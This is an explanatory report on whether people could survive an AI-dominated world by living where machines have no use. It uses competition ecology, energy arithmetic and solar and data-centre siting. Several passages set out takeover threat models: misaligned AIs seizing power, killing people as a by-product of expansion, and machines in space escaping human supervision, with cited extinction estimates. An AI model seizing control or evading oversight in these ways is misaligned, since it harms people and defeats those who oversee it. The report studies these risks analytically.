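# Whether humans could survive a machine-dominated world in places machines do not use

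## The question and the conditions survival would have to meet

Several writers on robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) have suggested that people could survive in a world run by machines if they lived where the machines had no reason to go, such as forests, mountains, tundra, remote islands and the open sea. This raises questions that ecologists, physicists and economists have studied in other settings: whether two populations can share a territory, how much heat a planet can shed, and what a powerful party does with land it could use but does not need.

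The strongest form of the proposal does not depend on goodwill from the machines. Robots and computers need electricity, minerals and a way to get rid of heat, but not topsoil, fish or breathable air. If the best sites for machines differ from the best sites for people, a machine industry guided only by its own costs would fill the first and pass over the second. People could then survive without defeating the machines, bargaining with them or giving them the right goals. In *The Limits to AIs*, for which he credits the AI model Claude as co-writer, the chemist Ugo Bardi compares the boundary to a treeline, above which grass grows because trees cannot. The proposal is appealing partly because it depends mostly on geography and cost, which people can investigate now, and much less on the motives of machines that do not exist yet.

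In this report, a *machine economy* means AI systems, robots, factories and power plants that together maintain and multiply themselves without human labour. A *machine-dominated world* is one in which the machine economy controls most energy, industry and force, whether or not its AI systems are hostile to people.

No machine economy exists today. Current AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and a system that drove away its human technicians would soon stop running. People also decide which models to copy and which to discard, though Bardi points out that developers are handing parts of that selection to other AI systems. The rest of this report therefore covers what would happen to people if AI systems stopped depending on them, and leaves open whether or when they will.

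### Where the idea comes from

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that fully automated companies would leave the cities for cheaper sites, perhaps ones that people find too hot, too dry or too remote. Later, he thought, high taxes on large and dangerous facilities would push industry off the planet, and Earth would be "reserved for the meek". By 1995 he was gloomier about how long this could last. *Superhumanism*, Platt's profile of him for *Wired* that year, reports his view that machines in space would escape human supervision when their parent companies failed, outgrow the machines on Earth and sooner or later find a use for Earth itself. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he told Platt. In the 2010s the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber also discussed machines leaving Earth. According to TelecomTV's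 *Moonshot*, he told a conference that most resources lie in space and very few in Earth's "thin film of biosphere". By 2024 some enthusiasts for rapid AI development were arguing that the size of the solar system would keep Earth safe. Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that machines with no concern for people would not give up even a tiny share of the Sun's output for them. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), the economics blogger Noah Smith explained why he does not much fear destruction by AI. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), he proposed speeding up the development of space so that people and AI would compete less for scarce resources on the ground.

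### Indifferent, hostile and protective machines

These writers have different machines in mind, and a good deal of the disagreement between them comes from that.

Indifferent machines neither value people nor aim to harm them. The proposal was made for this case, because only here does it matter whether the machines have a use for a particular place. This case also produces the sharpest disagreement. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of estimates from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. Bardi assumes much the same indifference but expects the machines to lose interest in most of the Earth's surface.

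Hostile machines aim to kill people or to do something to them that amounts to killing. Living in a place the machines have no use for offers little protection against them, because the people themselves are the target. Survival depends on whether people can hide, or whether finding them takes more resources than the machines will commit. An indifferent machine might also kill a great many people while seizing power, because killing them made success more likely. Redwood Research rates this as a much larger danger than machines that actively want to kill.

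Protective machines keep people alive because of the machines' own goals, a law or a bargain. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises scenarios of this kind from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one, people and superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) coexist thanks to property rights. In another, an AI runs society under strict rules that most people accept.

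A real machine-dominated world might contain all of these at once. Redwood Research observes that if even some of the powerful AI systems wanted rapid industrial growth, it would happen unless the others coordinated with them or fought them. So the attitude of the fastest-growing machines may matter more than the average attitude.

There are two kinds of refuge, one resulting from machines' indifference and the other from protection. An *unused niche* is a place where people can live and that machines gain nothing by occupying. A *granted reserve* is a place that machines could profitably use but leave to people by choice, rule or agreement. The two might look identical from inside, but they fail for different reasons. An unused niche disappears when costs change, for example when a cheaper solar panel makes cloudy ground worth covering. A granted reserve lasts as long as the motive or enforcement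 behind it. The Earth Moravec described in 1993 is a granted reserve, maintained by human voters, taxes and laws built into the machines. His later pessimism concerns machines no longer bound by those laws. Each kind of refuge therefore needs its own evidence, such as maps of cloudy, mineral-poor land for unused niches and signs that machines would be kind for granted reserves.

### Whose survival

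"Humanity survives" can mean that the species continues or that most people now alive do not die of the change. A hypothetical refuge that held 10,000 people and lasted indefinitely would preserve the species, but it would have room for only one in every 800,000 of the world's roughly eight billion people. Conversely, everyone alive today could live out a full life under machine care and leave no lasting population behind.

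Assuming that misaligned AIs (ones that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions) have taken over, Redwood Research puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%, where extinction means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. In the other 75% of cases, it expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected death toll, which is the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, is therefore about half of all people now alive (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51). These are one author's guesses, from what he calls "pretty low-effort notes", and one reader who commented on them thought it far less likely that AIs would care about people even a little. The estimate is useful mainly for its structure, in which the species survives in three cases out of four but about half of the expected deaths occur in those cases.

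Wilderness refuges matter mainly for the survival of the species. Whether they could help most people now alive depends on how many people they can feed.

### The five conditions

For people to last in an unused niche, five things have to be true together:

1. Unused land exists: there is some land or sea where people can live and where machines gain nothing by settling.
2. It feeds a lasting population, one large enough to come through bad years, epidemics and inbreeding.
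3. Air, water and climate stay livable there, whatever the machines do elsewhere.
4. Nobody attacks the people who live there.
5. The separation holds, generation after generation.

The conditions form a chain, since the failure of any one is enough to end the refuge. Abundant game does not help if the air becomes too hot to work in, and a mild climate does not help if the machines arrive in the third century. The chance that the whole chain holds is a product:

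P(survival) = P(land) × P(food, given land) × P(livable climate, given land and food) × P(no attack, given all of those) × P(separation holds, given all of those and no attack)

If each factor is 80%, the product is 64% after two conditions, 51% after three, 41% after four, and about 33% after all five. So a person could think each condition likely to be met and still have to conclude that at least one probably won't be. The 80% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured any of these chances. The product also can't exceed its smallest factor. If four conditions were certain to be met and the fifth had a 10% chance, the chance of meeting all five would be 10%.

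The word "given" matters in that formula because the conditions can be linked. Machines may avoid a region because it is dark, frozen or poor in minerals, and those same features make it harder to farm. If half of all wild places could feed a community but only a fifth of the places machines avoid could, the right factor for food would be one fifth. Some of these links may instead improve the chance of survival, since nobody has much reason to attack a small population on poor land.

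Multiplying probabilities this way can also mislead. Any plan looks hopeless if it is cut into fifty steps and each is given an 80% chance, because the product is about one in 70,000. Narrower steps should get higher probabilities, especially once the earlier ones have succeeded. The five conditions here are few enough to manage, and each could fail while the others held.

The number of refuges also matters. If ten communities each had a 20% chance of lasting, and their fates were independent, the chance that at least one lasted would be about 89%. Bad harvests in Patagonia and Siberia may be nearly independent, but a change in the atmosphere would affect both places. Scattering people therefore helps a great deal with local food shortages but very little with the condition on air, water and climate.

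Finally, the chain covers only one route to survival. If there were no unused land, people might still live on a reserve the machines granted them. The land condition would then be that machines leave alone land they could use, and the other four conditions would still apply.

### Energy, and how fast growth uses it up

Much of the argument depends on energy, because people and machines both need it and nearly all of it ends up as heat. A *watt* (W) is a rate of energy use or delivery equal to one joule per second. A human body uses about 100 W. *Watts per square metre* (W/m²) measure the rate at which energy reaches each square metre of a surface. By Bardi's figures, sunlight continuously delivers 1,360 W/m² in space at Earth's distance from the Sun, while the best sites on the ground average about 200 W/m² once night and weather are included.

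The large totals follow from these figures. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of about 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres (10¹⁴ is a one followed by fourteen zeros). At 1,360 W per square metre, it receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W. A sphere centred on the Sun, with a radius equal to Earth's distance, has an area of about 2.8 × 10²³ square metres, and multiplying that by the same 1,360 W/m² gives the Sun's total output.

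| | Watts | Relative to human energy use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion times |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,500 times |
| Human energy use (fuel and electricity) | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Metabolism of all human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 1/25 |

Two energy ratios can support either side of the debate, but neither settles what machines would do. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so most of the energy in the solar system is far from any human. The bodies of eight billion people run on about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so keeping them alive would take little energy from any machine that wanted to do so. It would take a larger share of land, because crops turn only a small part of sunlight into food.

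Later sections also use exponential growth, in which a quantity increases by the same percentage in each period. The quantity's *doubling time* is how long it takes to become twice as large. For modest growth rates, this is roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage, so an economy that grows at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. After *t* years, a quantity with doubling time *T* is 2 to the power *t*/*T* times its starting size.

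Human energy use would have to double about 13 times to equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth. That would take some 300 years at 3% growth a year, or 13 years if it doubled every year. Another 31 doublings would equal the entire output of the Sun. Machines that build copies of themselves can keep doubling for as long as materials, energy and sites last, and nobody knows how fast they would double. Some published forecasts imply very short doubling times. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* quotes Schmidhuber's prediction, from a 2016 talk, that trillions of self-replicating robot factories would occupy the asteroid belt in 2050. For a single factory that started work in 2030 to become a trillion by then, it would need 40 doublings, or one every six months.

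With such growth, a place that is unused now may not stay unused. A machine economy that covered 1% of the world's land would cover all of it in fewer than seven doublings if nothing slowed it down. More than nine tenths of the land would still be free of machines after the first three doublings, and the next four would cover the rest.

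## What happens when two populations compete for the same land

A machine economy that kept doubling would soon reach every place it could use, so whether people kept any land would depend on how much their needs overlapped with the machines'. Ecologists have a well-developed theory of this kind of competition. In *competitive exclusion*, one of two populations disappears because both depend on the same limiting resource, the resource whose shortage stops their growth. Two populations can avoid this by having different *niches*, the sets of conditions and resources under which each can sustain itself. Bardi bases his forecast on this theory, treating people and AI systems as rivals for land. He expects people to keep the regions where solar panels work badly.

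### Gause's experiments

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that the Soviet biologist Gause described in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism that eats bacteria, together in glass tubes. He put 20 of each species into five cubic centimetres of salt solution with a fixed ration of bacteria, which could not multiply there. Each day he stirred the tube, removed a tenth of the liquid, and counted and destroyed the organisms in it. He then replaced the old solution with fresh solution and a new ration of bacteria. Every other day he also rinsed the organisms to remove their wastes. For comparison, he grew each species alone in other tubes.

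Each species grown alone multiplied quickly, then slowed down and levelled off. When the two were grown together, both increased for about eight days, until they were eating the whole ration. The smaller species, *P. aurelia*, then gradually drove out the larger one, *P. caudatum*, over the rest of the 25-day experiment. In further experiments, one species also completely displaced the other.

The daily sampling removed a tenth of the population, which freed some food each day. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so it regained what it had lost and also took part of its rival's share. Something similar could happen between machines and people after a flood, a war or a crop failure, when the land goes to whichever population rebuilds first. Human populations rarely double in less than 20 years, so a machine economy that doubled every year would have a very large advantage.

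But *P. aurelia* was not the better competitor everywhere. In later work with two colleagues, Gause found that waste from the bacteria he had used as food slowed the growth of *P. caudatum*. Without those bacteria, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, but *P. aurelia* still tolerated accumulated waste better. Which species won depended on whether fast growth or tolerance of waste mattered more in a given tube. So machines could outcompete people over most of the Earth and still be the weaker competitor in some places.

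Gause also found two species that could live together. *The Principles of Biocoenology*, his later review, describes a mixture of *P. aurelia*, which fed mainly on bacteria in the upper layer of the liquid, and *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast that had settled at the bottom. Either species could live anywhere in the tube, but each did better in its own part. When Gause added more of one species, the mixture usually returned to its earlier proportions. Some mixtures did not recover, because one species was sensitive to the other's wastes.

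This result gives hope for coexistence with machines, but feeding in different places may not fully explain it. *P. bursaria* carries green algae inside its cell, and they use light to make sugars that feed it. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* reports an experiment in which *P. bursaria* coexisted with competitors that ate the same bacteria when it had its algae, but one species excluded the other when it did not. Gause's account of the diets is also in some doubt. Pritchard, Porter and Montagnes (2016), in *Did Gause Have a Yeast Infection?*, found that *P. aurelia* swallows yeast but cannot grow on it, and concluded that bacteria must have contaminated Gause's yeast experiments. The exclusion result is unaffected, because it came from tubes stocked with bacteria. But these findings suggest that having a food supply the rival can't take may matter more than living in a different part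 of the tube.

### The equations and what they require

Gause analysed his results with a pair of equations that ecologists now call the competitive Lotka–Volterra equations, after the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. With people as population 1 and machines as population 2, they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − a₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − a₂₁N₁) / K₂

The symbols have these meanings:

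- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations. The units could be millions of people and thousands of factories.
- dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which those sizes change over time, t.
- r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which each population grows, per unit, when it has plenty of room.
- K₁ and K₂ are the *carrying capacities*. A carrying capacity is the largest population a place can support indefinitely with a given way of life, here with the rival absent.
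- a₁₂ is how much one unit of machines costs people. If a₁₂ is 0.4, each unit of machines takes up the room of 0.4 units of people. a₂₁ is how much one unit of people costs machines.

The bracket divided by K₁ is the share of room still vacant. Without machines, N₂ is zero and the human population grows until N₁ reaches K₁. Machines take up some of that room, so people run out of it at a smaller population.

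To find out whether people persist, suppose that machines have filled the world up to K₂ and only a few people are left, so that N₁ is close to zero. The room left for people is then K₁ − a₁₂K₂. If this is positive, the survivors multiply. If it is negative, their numbers fall until nobody is left. People can therefore recover from small numbers only if

K₁ > a₁₂K₂

By the same reasoning, machines can establish themselves among people only if K₂ > a₂₁K₁. If neither condition holds, whichever population fills the place first keeps the other out. That might protect people today, since they were here first, but it would not help them once machines were dominant.

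The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in these conditions, but they mattered in Gause's tubes because his two species were almost exactly tied. In one version of the experiment, *P. aurelia* alone reached a volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* alone reached 64, on the same food. One unit of *P. aurelia* therefore ate about 0.61 times as much as one unit of *P. caudatum*, so both species used the same amount of food at full capacity. Food use alone could not determine the winner, so the species that grew faster after each day's removal won.

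When both conditions hold, the two populations settle at a stable mixture in which the number of people is

N₁ = (K₁ − a₁₂K₂) / (1 − a₁₂a₂₁)

For example, let the human capacity K₁ be 60 and let a₂₁ be 1. These numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| Machine capacity (K₂) | Cost of machines to people (a₁₂) | Room left for a few people (K₁ − a₁₂K₂) | People settle at | Machines settle at |
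| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | −40 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 20 | 33 | 67 |
| 125 | 0.4 | 10 | 17 | 108 |
| 150 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 150 |

In the first row, each unit of machines takes as much room as a unit of people, and people vanish. In the second row, the two overlap less, so about 33 units of people persist beside 67 units of machines. When the overlap stays the same but machine capacity rises to 150, perhaps because of better technology, people vanish again.

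The second row probably overestimates how many people there would be. With a₂₁ at 1, each unit of people displaces one unit of machines, which is why machines stop at 67 instead of 100. A machine economy that controlled most industry and force might build regardless of where people lived. If a₂₁ were 0, machines would reach 100 and people would settle at 20. The point at which people disappear is the same either way, because it doesn't depend on a₂₁.

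Rearranging that condition gives a₁₂ < K₁/K₂, so each time machine capacity doubles, the largest overlap that people can survive halves. Going from present human energy use to all the sunlight reaching Earth takes 13 doublings, which would reduce that limit by a factor of about 8,000. Separation therefore has to become more complete as the machine economy grows, and an arrangement that worked for fifty years could fail even if nobody changed it.

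The outcome is different in a true refuge, where machines cannot grow at all. Suppose 6 of the 60 units of human capacity lie in such places. N₂ is zero there, so the term a₁₂N₂ is also zero, and people persist at 6 units whether machine capacity elsewhere is 100 or 100,000. This holds only if the air and water in the refuge stay livable.

Seashores have refuges of this kind. Teaching notes from Surendranath College (2021) describe the ecologist Joseph Connell's work on two barnacles, *Chthamalus* and *Balanus*. *Chthamalus* tolerates drying out better, so it can live higher on the shore than *Balanus* can. Connell suggested that competitors and predators usually set the lower limit of a shore species' range, while physical conditions such as dryness more often set the upper limit. Bardi's treeline works in the same way. But engineers, human or artificial, can insulate a machine against cold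 or seal it against damp, while trees and barnacles cannot redesign themselves.

### How well the model fits machines

Machines do not eat, so they would compete with people mostly for land, fresh water and minerals. How much they compete depends on how the people live. Foragers need a lot of land per person and hardly any copper. Modern farmers need less land but depend on metals, fuel and fertiliser, so machines that took the minerals would lower the human carrying capacity even if they left the fields alone. Bardi expects something like this, with future humans living in regions that people and machines have already mined out and recycling the ruins of the old civilisation.

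The equations also treat a₁₂ as a constant, but for machines it would probably change. If the first solar farms went to empty desert, each would take almost nothing from people. As the machine economy grew, later ones would have to go on grazing land and then on cropland, so each would harm people more. Gause saw the coefficients change in his tubes. During the first days of one experiment, *P. caudatum* grew better with *P. aurelia* present than without it, apparently because the two together kept the bacteria at a better density. The effect disappeared as food ran short, and *P. aurelia* eventually drove *P. caudatum* out. So a period in which machines make people better off is weak evidence about what happens when resources become scarce.

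Populations can also limit each other without running short of food. In another set of experiments, Gause grew two species of yeast in a sugary liquid and found that alcohol, their waste product, stopped their growth before the sugar ran out. With little oxygen, one species made about 2.2 times as much alcohol as the other per unit volume of yeast. But each unit of that species reduced its rival's room to grow about 3.15 times as much as a unit of the rival did, so Gause suspected that other wastes also contributed. With more oxygen, both figures fell to 1.25. Counting only the land under factories and panels could therefore miss much of the harm that machines do to people living beside them.

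Planning is a bigger difference. A *Paramecium* multiplies whenever it can, while a centrally controlled machine economy could stop at a border or clear land decades before it had any use for it. The equations include neither possibility. Bardi answers that competitive exclusion doesn't require intentions, only things that are copied, vary, and differ in how well they persist. He thinks AI systems already fit that description. His answer is persuasive unless other machine systems restrain the ones that try to expand, which Redwood Research considers possible.

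Gause deliberately stirred his tubes and chose conditions that left only one niche. He pointed out that natural environments contain many niches, and that a species that loses in one may win in another. His experiment therefore shows what happens when there is no refuge, but provides no evidence about how many refuges a planet has.

### Moravec's marsupials

Moravec made the comparison with competing species himself, in his 1999 book *Robot*. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage at length in his widely read essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). In Joy's quotation, Moravec claims that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example is South America, which was separate from North America ten million years ago and had pouched versions of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose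 and joined the continents, he wrote, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and reproduction took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all the southern marsupials.

Recent fossil research does not support this account, at least for the predators. The pouched "tigers" were sparassodonts, close relatives of marsupials. *Diversity and disparity of sparassodonts (Metatheria) reveal non-analogue nature* places the peak of their diversity in the Early Miocene, which ended about 16 million years ago, though it describes the record as patchy. *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators* (Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti, 2022) dates the last of them to about 3 million years ago. By the time northern carnivores arrived, between 9 and 3 million years ago, sparassodonts had been losing species at a high rate for several million years.

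The most direct test compares sabre-toothed predators from North and South America. In *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American sabre-tooth*, Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024) used ancient temperature and rainfall at fossil sites to estimate where each species could have lived. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical climates), the southern species scored 0.10 against one northern sabre-tooth and 0.34 against another. An overlap of 0.34 would allow for competition, but all the southern species' fossils come from Argentina, where nobody has found that northern species. The southern species also tolerated a narrower range of climates, so they think environmental change is a more likely cause of its extinction.

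This evidence is thin, because the main comparison rests on 12 fossils of the southern species and 10 and 6 of the northern ones. With so few, two species could have met without leaving any trace. The comparison also covers climate but not diet, and it leaves out plant-eaters. Still, a decline lasting more than ten million years is very different from a rout lasting a few thousand. Moravec was also wrong about the other animals. South America's native hoofed mammals were not marsupials, and around a hundred species of opossum, which are marsupials, still live in Latin America. Almost half of South America's present mammals do have northern ancestors, which shows replacement, but that can happen either because a newcomer pushes the residents out or because the residents have already gone.

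Moravec's argument about people is about markets and political power, so it does not really depend on the marsupials, and fossils can neither support nor refute it. He expected robot companies to compete with each other for matter, energy and space, and push prices so high that people could no longer afford to live. He also thought that taxes and other government action could support people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while".

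At least five human species were alive 50,000 years ago and only one is left, which Bardi attributes to overlapping niches rather than deliberate extermination. Researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared, and climate, disease, violence and small numbers are all possible causes. Some of their DNA survives because they interbred with modern humans, and most people outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from them. People and machines could not interbreed, so humans could not partly survive in this way.

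### What introduced species have done

People have carried thousands of species to new places over the past few centuries, providing many unplanned tests of the theory. Competition from introduced species has rarely wiped out a native species by itself. Predators have done far more damage. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and eliminated most of the island's native forest birds within about forty years. Rats, cats and stoats have done the same to birds on many other islands. In New Zealand, by contrast, roughly 2,000 introduced plant species now grow wild alongside a similar number of native ones, yet only a handful of the native plants have died out.

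Some of those natives may still be dying out, because long-lived plants can take centuries to disappear. Competition also removes species from large areas without making them extinct. North American grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels across most of England and Wales. The greys compete with them for food and carry a virus that kills them. Red squirrels survive on islands that the greys have not reached and in some large conifer forests, where the small seeds suit the greys less well. These forests are close to an unused niche, but a few greys passing through can still bring the virus.

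New Zealand's native plants live beside introduced ones, but this does not show that people could live beside machines. An introduced weed uses the same soil and rain as its neighbours and leaves gaps between its own plants, whereas a solar farm or a mine changes the ground so much that little else can live there. This is habitat loss, which endangers far more species worldwide than competition from introduced species does. In the equations, habitat loss lowers K₁, which can make people die out even if a₁₂ is small.

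### Great apes and other large mammals

Wild animals that live beside people are probably the closest existing parallel to humans living beside machines. People have far more power than gorillas, and do not hate them or compete with them for leaves. Bardi cites chimpanzees and bonobos as a case where separate niches have worked, because people do not want to live in trees in a hot, wet forest.

Every species of great ape other than humans is endangered or critically endangered, and together they number fewer than a million, against eight billion people. There are roughly 300,000 western gorillas and between 170,000 and 300,000 chimpanzees, and both are in decline. Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. People caused these losses without living in the trees themselves, because they wanted the forest's timber, farmland, palm oil, minerals and meat. A refuge from machines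 would likewise need to contain nothing they consider worth extracting, which is a much harder condition to meet than being somewhere they would not want to be based.

Remoteness has helped the apes but has not reliably protected them. Most western gorillas live outside parks, and they do best in forests far from roads. But hunters follow new roads into remote forests. Many of the orangutans that disappeared from Borneo had lived in forest that was still standing, and Ebola killed large numbers of gorillas in central African forests where hardly anyone lived.

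The clearest recoveries have come from protection. Mountain gorillas live on a few mountains surrounded by some of the most densely farmed land in Africa, so they are not remote. Rangers guard them, vets treat them and tourists pay to see them. Their numbers in the Virunga mountains more than doubled between the early 1980s and the mid-2010s, and counts published in the late 2010s found just over 1,000 in total. Southern white rhinos numbered fewer than 100 around 1900, and after a century of guarding and breeding there are more than 15,000. Both species are in a position like that of people living in a reserve granted by machines.

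Even successful protection leaves few animals. According to a 2023 estimate, wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, compared with about 390 million tonnes for people and 630 million tonnes for livestock. Most large mammals have so far avoided extinction, but they retain only a small part of their former range and numbers. A similar outcome for people would save the species but not most people now alive.

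## Which places machines need and which they can do without

Gorillas and orangutans lost forest because it held things people could use. Which places machines might leave alone likewise depends on what a machine economy would use, mainly electricity, cooling, water, minerals, level ground and transport links. No single environment supplies all of these cheaply, and several of the places where they are cheapest are also places where people live well.

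### What a machine economy would use

Electricity is the largest need. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that data centres, which house the computers behind AI and other online services, used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is an average of 55 gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts), about 0.3% of human energy use. Solar power is cheap in deserts, hydropower in wet mountains, and wind power on open coasts and plains. Gas turbines and nuclear reactors can run almost anywhere that has fuel deliveries and cooling. Machines that relied on solar power would therefore leave different land unused than machines that relied on wind or nuclear power.

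Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which has to be removed. The IEA estimates that in an AI data centre, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator produces as much heat as 30 gas boilers. Cold air and cold water remove heat cheaply, which favours high latitudes, lakes and coasts. Deserts are less suitable because they are hot by day and short of water, but a cable can carry power from solar panels in a desert to computers on a cooler coast.

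Chip factories, mines and many cooling systems also need fresh water. Machines could make it from seawater using a few kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. Chip factories can afford this more easily than wheat farms can, so the need for water gives machines less reason than people to occupy rainy land.

Minerals are harder to get elsewhere, because mines have to go where the ore is. Some large deposits lie where few people live, such as the copper of the Atacama desert and the nickel and iron of the Arctic. But tropical rain also creates ore. Over millions of years it washes other elements out of the ground and leaves aluminium and nickel behind, so much of the world's supply of both comes from warm, wet countries such as Guinea and Indonesia. Most solar panels have aluminium frames, so a rainforest too cloudy for solar power could still contain metal needed to make panels. Mines cover well under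 1% of the world's land, but the roads to them make much more of it accessible.

Level ground suits both solar farms and crops. *Optimizing Utility-Scale Solar Siting for Local Economic Benefits and Regional Decarbonization* (2025), which maps sites in the United States, excludes slopes steeper than 10° for solar farms and 19° for wind turbines. It also excludes wetlands, forests and ice for solar. Steep mountains are therefore a more promising refuge than plains, though they are worse farmland. Forests and wetlands are less secure than these exclusions suggest, because machines with no interest in wildlife could clear the forests and drain the wetlands.

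Transport links matter because factories need heavy materials and ships carry them most cheaply. Good harbours, navigable rivers and existing power lines are mostly in populated regions. Machines could build harbours and power lines elsewhere, but at first using the existing ones would take less work.

### A treeline for machines

Bardi bases his division between the places machines need and those they don't almost entirely on solar power. He thinks AI systems would not use fossil fuels or uranium, because sunlight is more abundant and easier to exploit. Panels work best on flat, dry land with few clouds, so he expects machines to favour the Sahara, the Atacama, central Australia, the Gobi and the American Southwest, where few people have traditionally lived.

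He lists four kinds of region where solar panels do badly: tropical wet forests, where he says clouds cut output by 40 to 60%; land beyond about 60° latitude; coasts with persistent cloud; and monsoon belts. Machines could still build in these regions, but he expects them to use their limited resources to build in orbit instead, where sunlight is stronger and never stops. They would keep some equatorial land to power mines for metals that are scarce in space, and people would have the temperate and polar regions. This division doesn't fit tropical wet forests well, because they are poor places for panels but many of them lie in the equatorial zone he expects machines to keep.

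Bardi estimates that 30 to 40% of ice-free land is poorly suited to solar panels but reasonably good for people to live in. He gives no source for the figure, and the evidence supports only part of it.

The high latitudes are the best case for places that machines could do without. *Optimum design of tracking bifacial solar farms* (2020) models solar panels that turn to follow the sun and collect light on both faces. Snow and ice, and the deciduous needle-leaved forests that grow mainly in Siberia, were the least suitable of its 17 land types. But these places are not very good for people either. Roughly a tenth of the world's ice-free land lies north of 60°N, but well under 1% of the world's people live there.

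The same model's results contradict him on forests. Average yields are highest in broadleaf forests, including evergreen ones, though savannas and deserts also do well. This is surprising because the Sahara usually ranks well above the Congo basin on solar maps. An average over a whole land type can also hide its cloudiest parts. Still, a panel in the central Amazon would probably produce two-thirds to three-quarters of what it would in the Sahara. The modellers advise against building in broadleaf forests because of their wildlife, which indifferent machines would not consider.

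Evidence from existing solar farms supports this. Rehman, Paletta and Song (2026), in *Global Solar Siting from Geospatial Embeddings*, trained a model on 38,591 solar sites to recognise the kind of land developers choose. They tested it on later installations in thirteen countries, where it typically ranked a real site above a random piece of land about 90% of the time. After the usual restrictions on building, 5.6% of the world's land was highly suited to solar. Allowing cropland raised this to 9.8%, so more than two fifths of the highly suited land is cropland.

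Some of the other 90% would still be useful to machines. A third of installed solar capacity in the study stands outside the most suitable fifth of the land. Germany, despite its clouds, and India, despite its monsoon, each have more than 100 GW of panels. The model is also based on sites chosen by developers who had to consider planning rules and nearby power lines, so it may underrate places that machines would be willing to use.

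Bardi needs a cut-off, a solar output below which machines would not build, and he does not give one. Trees have such a limit, but solar output falls gradually. A panel in Ireland produces roughly half as much electricity a year as the same panel in Namibia, so halving the whole cost of building a solar farm would make Irish solar power about as cheap as Namibian solar power was before. Panel prices fell by about 90% during the 2010s. Perhaps 30 to 40% of land gets below-average sunshine, but the part that is both livable and worthless to machines must be smaller. It could be close to zero if panels became cheap enough and machines kept growing.

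### Industry in places people avoid

In 1993, Moravec forecast that automated companies would start near cities and then leave them. He based this on the price of land rather than on sunlight. Besides hot, dry and remote sites, he mentioned cold, poisonous and deep underground ones.

Moravec and Bardi agree about deserts but not about the cold. Tundra and remote islands are obvious places for people to retreat to, but according to Moravec they also suit factories with no staff, because the cold air would cool the computers for free and the noise would not disturb any neighbours. If he is right, people who fled to these places would find machines there.

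But Moravec's forecast assumes that machines pay for land. His companies buy their sites, pay taxes and sell to human customers, and unpleasant land is cheap because few people want it. He suggested that poorer countries could attract these companies by offering locations and raw materials at lower tax rates. Machines that took land without paying would have no reason to prefer a frozen plateau to a fertile plain beside a harbour, where building and shipping are easier. So his forecast fits a world in which people still own the good land and do not need a refuge. Without property rights, the safest places would be those where building is difficult, such as steep, wet and badly connected ones.

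### Where machines are going now

So far, most AI data centres are being built near people, as in the first stage of Moravec's forecast. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) counted 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Data centres also tend to cluster, according to IEA (2025), and the largest then under construction would use as much electricity as two million households.

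Most data centre operators prefer to connect to the grid, the IEA found, which gives them a reason to build near existing power lines. But connections are slow, so some American developers are building their own gas-fired power stations. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of this kind of power worldwide by 2030. Local opposition gives operators a reason to build elsewhere. In November 2026, voters in ten US states backed restrictions on data centres. In Saxena (2026), *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, satellite executives argue that these restrictions strengthen the case for computing in orbit. This is close to the mechanism that Moravec described, and it works only while people's votes affect policy.

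A few projects have gone to harsher places, though companies have announced much more than they have built.

| Setting | Built or tested | Announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desert | Many data centres around Phoenix, Arizona | A 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 0.2 GW due in 2026 |
| Far north | Meta's data centre in Luleå, Sweden, open since 2013 | A 0.23 GW site near Narvik, Norway |
| Under the sea | Small commercial modules off Hainan, China, from 2023 | A 0.024 GW wind-powered project off Shanghai, with the first phase complete in 2025 |
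| Afloat | A barge in Stockton, California, opened in 2021 | A converted ship, planned for 2027 by the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines |
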